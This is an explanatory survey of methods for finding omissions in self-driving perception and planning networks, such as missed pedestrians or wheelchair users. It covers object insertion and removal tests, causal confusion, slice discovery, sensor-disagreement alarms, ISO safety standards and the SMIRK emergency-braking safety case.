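In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) tested eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, by inserting extra objects into photographs. The detections of everything else should have stayed the same, but they changed in 38,345 of 292,206 images. In one street scene, adding a vehicle made a detector stop detecting a cyclist and several cars.

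Wang and Su left the inserted object out of the comparison, since a detector might miss it only because it looked pasted in. This avoids false alarms, but a detector that ignored every inserted pedestrian could still pass the test.

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did check whether detectors found the inserted object, in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* They used an image generator to add strange objects to images of roads, then tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt describes. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 582 of 3,539 generated objects (16%) and 25 of 179 real ones (14%). Misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was, and in some scenes the detectors missed the object almost every time. An auditor should therefore vary a pedestrian's position as well as their appearance.

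Many cars also use lidar. If a test adds a pedestrian to the camera image but not to the lidar data, the two conflict, and the system might reasonably discount the pedestrian. *MultiTest* (2024) avoids this conflict by inserting each object consistently into both.

### Changes that should make no difference

Engineers often don't know the right steering angle for a frame, but they may know how the angle should change when the frame changes. Programmers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applied the idea to steering networks, gives the example of testing a sine function by checking that sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), which doesn't require knowing the correct value of either.

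In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three of the best networks from a steering competition run by the online school Udacity. They altered road images with rain, fog, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and small shifts and rotations. They required the steering to stay nearly the same and found thousands of violations.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran six driving models on real frames they had edited by either painting out a pedestrian near the car's path or darkening the image to resemble night. In every model, removing the pedestrian moved the plan less than half as far as darkening the image did. Three of the models planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes, one of them by 37%.

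To reveal an omission, a rule must require the output to change, such as "with a pedestrian in its path, the car must stop or go round". A rule that the output should stay the same cannot do this, because a network that ignores all pedestrians can satisfy it perfectly.

### Removing road users

Removal suits scenes that already contain the object. Yang and colleagues removed a pedestrian from each of 246 scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so they also ran the models with input speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 of 4,428 combinations of model, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. The researchers counted a plan as genuine avoidance if putting the pedestrian back moved it by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) met this standard.

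The second condition matters because a plan can change in the wrong direction. One model, SimLingo, shifted its plan towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, which may partly explain this result.

The paired comparison also reveals models that are safe for the wrong reason. DiffusionDrive planned to drive only half as far as the human driver did, so its path seldom reached the pedestrian's position, whether or not the pedestrian was in the image.

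In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted 21 kinds of hazard into 3,181 real scenes and also measured how far plans shifted separately from whether they were safe. Across seven models, plans shifted by an average of 1.25 to 2.20 metres but still entered the hazard region in 78% to 92% of cases. The model whose plans shifted most still entered it in 79%.

Removing road users from a scene one at a time can show which one made a model stop. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed each object that a detector found in 210 scenes and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by an earlier Alpamayo model. The object with the largest effect was a car in 37% of scenes, a person in 23%, a traffic light in 20% and a tennis racket in one scene. On average, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres and removing a green one moved it by 0.23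 metres.

However, the rankings are unstable. The model samples its paths at random, and only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank across three random seeds. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object, but sampling noise would produce the same instability. Running the unedited scene several times with different seeds would show how much the path varies by chance, and removing an object should count as having an effect only if it moves the path further than that. Panda and colleagues also blanked out every camera but the front one, so the model was working under unusual conditions.

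### Closed-loop simulation

All of these driving tests are open-loop, meaning the model makes one plan and the scene does not respond. A model that fails to brake in the tested frame might brake half a second later. A model might also detect a pedestrian in one frame and lose them in the next, as Apollo did. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan and produces the next view, and the model plans again, until the car passes or hits the pedestrian.

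Older simulators draw their scenes with computer graphics, which a model trained on real images may handle badly. Theodoridis and colleagues describe several alternatives. NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM reconstruct recorded streets in 3D, so the simulator can render the view from wherever the car goes. NavSafe (2026) does the same for the kind of recordings NAVSIM uses.

Generative simulators can also change how other road users behave. *CounterScene* (2026) picks the vehicle whose behaviour most affects the outcome and changes only that vehicle's behaviour. In one scene, it stopped a trailing vehicle from braking normally, which led to a high-speed rear-end crash. Such a crash is evidence of an omission only if the car under test could have avoided it, so an auditor has to check that too.

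Theodoridis and colleagues point out that these simulators redraw the whole picture. Comparing a simulated run with the original recording therefore mixes the effect of the pedestrian with that of the redrawing. It is better to compare two simulations of the scene, one with the pedestrian and one without.

### Good predictions from the wrong cue

Closed-loop driving can also reveal that a network predicts recorded driving well for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues call this problem causal misidentification, or causal confusion, and use the dashboard light as their example.

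Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, in which the driver brakes 50 times for 20 frames each, and the light comes on and goes off one frame after the pedal moves. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on starts and stops braking one frame late each time. It therefore gets two frames wrong per braking episode, or 100 in total, which is an accuracy of 99%. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking. It fails on all 50 occasions, although it would do extremely well in a test on held-out recordings.

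De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the screen in the video game Pong. A network trained with this extra information predicted recorded moves better than one trained without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in the game GTA V, in which a network that received the car's past path had a lower prediction error than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

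Theodoridis and colleagues found a related pattern in ReCogDrive. Over three stages of training, its score on NAVSIM's ordinary scenes rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the safety it gained from having a standing pedestrian in its input fell from 5.0 points to 0.6 at speeds below 20 km/h. A model's benchmark score can therefore rise even as the model responds less to something it should attend to, though this result doesn't show that the model had learned a wrong cue.

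An intervention sets the light and the pedestrian separately, which breaks the link between them. The table shows what three networks would do, where 1 means braking.

| Light | Pedestrian | Uses only the light | Uses either | Uses only the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| On | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most recorded scenes match the first or last row, where the three networks agree. Inserting a pedestrian while the light is off shows which network ignores pedestrians, and turning the light on when the road is empty distinguishes the other two from each other.

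Adding, removing or changing objects shows what a network uses, but de Haan and colleagues also wanted to learn what it should use. They trained one network to act on any subset of the input variables, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that gave the highest reward. On two simple control tasks, this identified the variables that had caused the expert's actions within a few dozen rounds. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed action.

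*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the system's starting state to decide which variables the learner should discard. Discarding a variable that the expert relied on would make the learner ignore something it should attend to. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never does this. It demonstrates the method on two simple control tasks, not on driving.

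### How many insertions are enough

Suppose a network passes every one of *n* independent insertion tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper limit of the failure rate with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

No failures in 300 insertions therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1%, and none in 3,000 bounds it at about 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 raises that limit to about 0.16%. If the cars in a large fleet meet a pedestrian in their path a million times a year, even a 0.1% limit allows up to 1,000 failures.

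The bound holds only for scenes like those sampled. If all the inserted pedestrians are adults on foot, 3,000 passes give no bound for wheelchair users. Bounding that rate at 1% takes 300 insertions of wheelchair users, and night, rain and any other condition of interest each need their own 300.

The tests must also be independent. *ReactBench-AD* combines 3,228 NAVSIM scenes with three objects and four distances, which gives 38,736 edited scenes. But a network that fails at one distance will often fail at the next, so the effective number of independent tests is much closer to 3,228, or even lower if many scenes come from the same drives.

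Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to show a problem in each of their six models, which is that lighting changes the plan more than the pedestrian does. Deciding whether the pedestrian has any effect on safety takes more frames, between 57 and 1,326 for five of the models, because few frames require a reaction.

### Unnatural edits

A pedestrian inserted into an image may have flaws that people don't notice but that affect the network's output. The network might then fail to recognize a person it would brake for in reality, or it might brake because of a seam around the person rather than the person.

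One way to check the edits is to run an independent detector on the edited images. In *ReactBench-AD*, a standard detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of front-camera images, so unrecognizable objects do not explain most failures to react. *MObI* (2025), which inserts objects with an image generator, reports only a modest drop in detection scores. After Yang and colleagues painted out pedestrians, a detector still found 8.5% of them. They also painted patches onto empty road, which shifted the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

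Other errors need human inspection. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that generative editing "can fail silently", for example by altering the road layout or other road users, and two people checked every image. Luo and colleagues relied mainly on a model to review their edits. When they inspected 168 approved images by hand, five failed. If about 3% of its edits are faulty, a benchmark cannot establish a failure rate of 0.1%, however many scenes it contains.

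The best evidence that ReCogDrive's failures do not depend on artificial images comes from a test that used unedited ones. Theodoridis and colleagues took 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead and changed only the speed reported to the model, so that its own car seemed to be heading for a collision. The model's plans were safe in 6.8% of cases.

They then used edited scenes to retrain the part of the model that produces the car's path. A third of the training examples had the object beside the path instead of in it, so that the model could not learn to brake for every pasted object. The share of safe plans in the real scenes rose to 54.2%, and the model's score on ordinary driving barely changed.

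### Bias from masking

Covering a pedestrian with a black rectangle is easier than painting in a plausible road, but the rectangle itself can change the model's output. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They found that a ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when they blacked out the least relevant parts of a photograph first. LIME depends on such masks, and its explanations for this network varied across mask colours almost as much as random explanations did.

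The bias can hide an omission. If a network ignores a pedestrian but reacts to the black rectangle covering them, the output changes and the pedestrian appears to matter. Putting a rectangle of the same size on an empty stretch of road would reveal this. Jain and colleagues reduced the bias by training the network on images with half of the patches missing, but this produces a different network from the one under test. Inserting a pedestrian avoids the bias because it leaves no missing pixels to fill.

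### Objects that interact

Changing one object at a time can miss the effect of redundant objects, such as a pedestrian and a car already braking for the pedestrian. Finding that effect requires testing combinations of the objects, as in the table for the dashboard light.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. The busiest scenes in Panda and colleagues' study contained 32 detected objects, which gives 496 pairs and more than four billion subsets. An auditor can test only a few of these, and should start with the other reasons to brake, such as a red light or a stopped car. Removing all of them leaves the pedestrian as the only reason.

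Real drivers would brake or swerve for a person in the road, but when the person is edited into a recording, the other cars carry on as before. A network that normally relies on how other cars react may therefore fail the test but still stop on a real busy street. The failure is still worth finding, because an empty street would have no other cars to react.

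## Finding omissions that nobody thought to test for

An insertion test can show that a driving network ignores wheelchair users, but only if somebody thinks of inserting one. Reference maps have the same limitation. To find things they haven't thought to test for, engineers can search a model's errors for patterns, record disagreements while a car is driving, or work backwards from possible harms.

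### Patterns in the errors

Suppose a labelled test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs. A detector misses 500 of the pedestrians (5%), including 12 of the 20 wheelchair users (60%). An engineer who looks through the misses in random order will see a wheelchair user only about once in 42 pictures and may not notice the pattern.

A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, and an error slice is one on which the model does unusually badly. Slice discovery software searches for error slices automatically. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step algorithm of the same name.

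First, Domino uses a network such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, and CLIP can embed text in the same space.

Second, Domino divides the pictures into groups by fitting a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of clusters *S_j*. It looks for the clusters that maximize

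$$\sum_i \log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where *z_i* is the embedding of picture *i*, *y_i* its correct label and *ŷ_i* the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the errors matter compared with the content. If γ is zero, the groups depend only on what the pictures show. If it is very large, all the missed pedestrians end up together, whatever they look like.

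Third, Domino names each group by averaging the group's embeddings, subtracting the class average, and picking the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For the missed wheelchair users, subtracting the average pedestrian embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "wheelchair".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known error slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices by making a subgroup rare, correlating the label with something else, or giving a subgroup wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, it ranked the correct name for the slice first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. The researchers warn that such tools can give engineers a false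 sense of security.

When they replaced the CLIP embeddings of photographs with the tested classifier's own internal activity, the results were nearly 15 percentage points worse. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a correlated feature, probably because its activity then contained that feature. This matters for omissions because if a network has never learned to represent wheelchairs, its activity contains little that the software can use to group wheelchair users, so the search needs an embedding from another network.

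### From a group of errors to a correct description

A group of errors can also give a false picture of the model. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. An algorithm that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier always fails on such pictures. They point out that nobody can count an algorithm's false discoveries without a complete list of the model's weaknesses. They therefore train models on simple artificial images they generate, so that the models have exactly the weaknesses they choose.

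In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these groups. They showed 15 computer science students pictures in which a network had failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on pictures matching it was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the class.

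By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot, an algorithm from Plumb and colleagues, and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures on display were no more likely to be correct (60%, compared with 61% overall for the two algorithms). Only a quarter of the groups were described the same way by all three people who saw them. Anyone who uses slice discovery should therefore test each description on more pictures, including ones the model gets right.

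Recent methods build this check into the search. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model generates descriptions of what might make a task difficult, such as "bicycle at night", and captions of image regions provide further patterns. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description only if the detector's error rate rises with the score. In one example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few examples to reach a conclusion about cars mostly hidden by trees.

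Zhang and colleagues tested the method on errors by four object detectors. For missed objects, 79% of its ten best matches to a known error slice belonged to that slice. The figure was 72% for *HiBug2* (2025), which tags objects and searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. The method also identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a problem for one detector. Retraining that detector with extra weight on such pictures raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures raised it only to 28.6.

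The benchmark is less informative about failures that nobody has thought of. Three researchers wrote its list of 21 error slices for detectors, annotators spent 1,500 hours matching pictures to the benchmark's slices, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with correct answers everywhere else, so the benchmark contains no error outside the list. The method also depends heavily on prior knowledge. Of its ten best matches, 62% were correct when it used only the language model's suggestions, 21% when it used only patterns from the data, and 73% when it used both. A language model can lengthen a list of tests with little effort, but its suggestions are probably more often familiar difficulties than new ones.

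A larger problem is that these methods search labelled pictures in which the failure has already happened. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes slice discovery as "bounded by passive evaluation datasets". If a dataset contains no wheelchair users, or its labels leave them out, there are no errors to group. *HiBug2* also predicts error slices it has not seen, but only those its tags can describe. The performance of the classifiers it tested fell by up to 64.6% on the predicted slices.

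### Disagreement over time and between cameras

Slice discovery requires labels, and a fleet of cars records far more video than anyone can label. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) looks for missed cars in unlabelled video by checking whether a detector's outputs contradict each other.

One check compares successive frames. If a tracker predicts a car where the detector finds nothing, the detector may have missed one. The other check uses a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software calculates how far each part of the scene shifts between them, transfers the detections from one picture to the other, and looks for cars that the detector found in only one.

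Some contradictions are false alarms, for example when the tracker drifts or something hides the car from one camera. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognize real misses from properties such as the box's size, position and overlap with other boxes. They trained the system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI, a set of real street recordings.

The table shows results for three detectors. Average precision summarizes the share of alarms that are correct as the classifier's threshold varies from strict to lenient, and a perfect score is 1. For a system that flags every contradiction, it equals the share of contradictions that are real misses.

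| Detector | Over time, every contradiction flagged | Over time, with classifier | Stereo, every contradiction flagged | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Without the classifier, between 13% and 46% of alarms were false. The classifier reduced false alarms considerably. ThirdEye's two best versions had a larger share of false alarms, though they predicted a different kind of failure.

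These scores count only misses that produced a contradiction, so they don't measure what share of all missed cars the alarms found. RRC's F1 score, which combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are correct, allows a rough estimate. Adding the flagged cars to RRC's detections raised the score from 83.95% to 87.52%. If all the detections were correct before and after, the alarms recovered about a fifth of the missed cars.

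The overlap between the two checks also suggests that many misses remained. For RRC, the check over time flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo check flagged 1,509, but they shared only 493. Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Applied here, it gives 1,335 × 1,509 / 493, or about 4,090 misses, of which the two checks together found 2,351. The estimate is rough because false alarms tend to raise it and because it assumes that the checks are independent and that any miss could trigger either one. A car that the detector never reports can't trigger either check, so a low estimate would not prove that few misses remain.

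The classifier takes only about 5 milliseconds per frame, and nobody has to label the video. The alarms can also show where to look for a cause. In recordings from Oxford, Ramanagopal and colleagues found that the alarms were about twice as frequent at some intersections as at others that seemed similar.

### Other sensors and internal activity

A car with several types of sensor can compare them in the same way. If lidar detects a person-sized object where the camera network detects nothing, the network may have missed a pedestrian. This check can work even if the camera network never detects the person, but it does not show which sensor is right. In the Tempe crash, the check could have raised an alarm before the woman was visible in the forward camera recordings.

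A third kind of alarm examines the detector's internal activity. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) reports that when a detector misses a traffic sign, its feature maps usually still contain strongly active regions, some of which match the sign's position. Others are unrelated to the sign, so a second step has to identify the ones that match. This approach suits objects that the network represents internally but does not detect, and is much less likely to find a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the network's activity. Miller and colleagues point out that these early alarms relied on indirect signals because nobody had yet studied why detectors miss objects.

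None of these comparisons can reveal a blind spot that both sides share. Suppose a camera network misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and a lidar network misses 300. If the misses are independent, the networks have only about 6 in common, and a comparison could catch the camera's other 194 or so. But if 50 of the 10,000 are wheelchair users whom neither network recognizes, the networks share at least those 50 misses, and the comparison can't reveal them.

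Shared blind spots are plausible because networks often learn from similar data. If the people who labelled the training data left out wheelchair users in both the camera pictures and the lidar scans, using different sensors will not help much. A check that uses lidar only to detect solid objects in the road avoids this problem because it does not need to recognize them, but it also raises alarms for bins, bushes and other harmless objects.

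### Working backwards from harm

Engineers can do a hazard analysis without a recorded failure. They ask who could get hurt, which behaviour of the car would cause the injury, and what the car would have to detect to avoid it. For example, if the car could hit a person in the road by failing to brake, it must detect that person early enough to stop. The engineers can include wheelchair users among the people at risk even if none appear in the training data.

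ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. A network that runs as designed but ignores a pedestrian has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them as hazards from "correct but inadequate function".

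Under ISO 21448, engineers identify hazards and then look for triggering conditions, circumstances that could make the system behave dangerously, such as low sun or a person half hidden by a parked car. If the system responds badly to one, they change the system. They then test it in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the standard also requires monitoring after release. Slice discovery and disagreement alarms are two ways to carry out the required search for unknown hazardous scenarios.

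ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive requirements for the AI system from several sources, including the safety requirements for the function it serves, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also lists checking how well the training and test data cover those inputs, and monitoring the AI while it runs. For wheelchair users, this would mean naming them in the input definition, checking that the data contain enough of them, and adding requirements to address any failures on the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use the specification with ISO 26262, and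 with ISO 21448 as well if the system has complex sensors.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. It argues that existing standards do not provide that step for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Without it, a team can list the right objects but have no sound basis for deciding how often the network may miss them.

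### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example of this kind of reasoning. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Radar detects an object on a collision course, a camera network decides whether it is a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects anything too unlike the training images. The team worked before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, following AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, and a draft of ISO 21448.

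At a workshop, the team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. Missing a pedestrian was more likely to be fatal, but the driver could still brake, whereas they could do nothing about sudden unnecessary braking. From these hazards, the team wrote requirements. The camera network must recognize pedestrians whom the car would reach within four seconds, which at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h means within about 78 metres. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and must recognize pedestrians of any size and appearance. The team then derived requirements for the data, such as including pictures from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and of people partly out of view.

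Reviewers added the requirements about size and appearance to the list during a formal inspection, in which people from several organizations read the document from different perspectives. The team also used capture–recapture on the reviewers' separate lists to estimate how much work remained.

The list still has gaps. It covers only upright pedestrians, so it leaves out someone lying on the road, like the woman beneath the Cruise taxi. It also requires every type of pedestrian to be included, but the team took the types from the simulator's catalogue, which gave them men, women, boys and male road workers. The requirements could therefore omit wheelchair users, and training and test data that also omitted them would still comply.

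The simulator also makes it hard to search for unknown hazards because, as Borg and colleagues note, "nothing ever appears in our simulated scenarios unless we add it". They chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. This selection can miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as a child who is running and far away. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two.

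### What the SMIRK tests revealed

The most useful results came from testing groups of pedestrians separately. The camera network missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but 16% of those at the edge of the picture. Each group had 165 misses, which suggests that almost all the close-range misses were people entering or leaving the view.

The anomaly detector then created a new omission. The team needed it to prevent unnecessary braking, because the camera network on its own reported too many false pedestrians. The detector fixed that problem but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. Each adult group in these tests contained a single simulated figure. At all distances, misses of the male road worker rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 69,000 pictures, while misses of a woman in business clothes rose from 74 to 87. The road worker accounted for 92%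 of the additional misses.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, since 3.2% is below the limit of 7%. But one written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, and the complete system's result was 2.3%. It passed only because the tests applied a limit of 3%. Without the anomaly detector, the result was 0.13%.

The numerical limits also illustrate the criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. The team took its required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it was adequate, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of injuries.

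This work takes a lot of effort. The safety case has 34 parts and came out of a two-year project, even though SMIRK only handles rural roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A city taxi would need a much longer list, and engineers would have to update it as the car entered new areas.

### Using saliency to explain a failure

Engineers often look for error slices by reading saliency maps. Eyuboglu and colleagues object that this is slow and prone to confirmation bias. Maps are more useful once another method has found a failure, because engineers can then use them to form a hypothesis about specific pictures.

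For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector is more likely to have a problem with something particular to the road worker than with men in general. The test results list him under male pedestrians, so they don't separate the two explanations. But in an earlier test whose only male figure wore business-casual clothes, the detector raised the number of misses only from 99 to 109.

The anomaly detector tries to rebuild each picture and averages the squared errors over the pixels, so the errors map exactly how much each pixel contributes to the score. If they were largest over the worker's jacket, an engineer might suspect the clothing and could test this by changing the jacket in the simulator and repeating the same walk. If the misses continued, the hypothesis would be wrong, however convincing the map looked. The engineer might then vary the worker's proportions, because SMIRK stretches each detected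 person to a standard shape before checking for anomalies.

The same approach works for an ordinary detector. Zhang and colleagues found that errors increased when a person partly hid a bicycle, but those bicycles might also have been smaller or further away. A D-RISE map of a missed bicycle might suggest that the detector relies on the wheel that the person is covering. To test this, an engineer could take an image of a fully visible bicycle and insert a person in front of the wheel, then in front of the frame instead.
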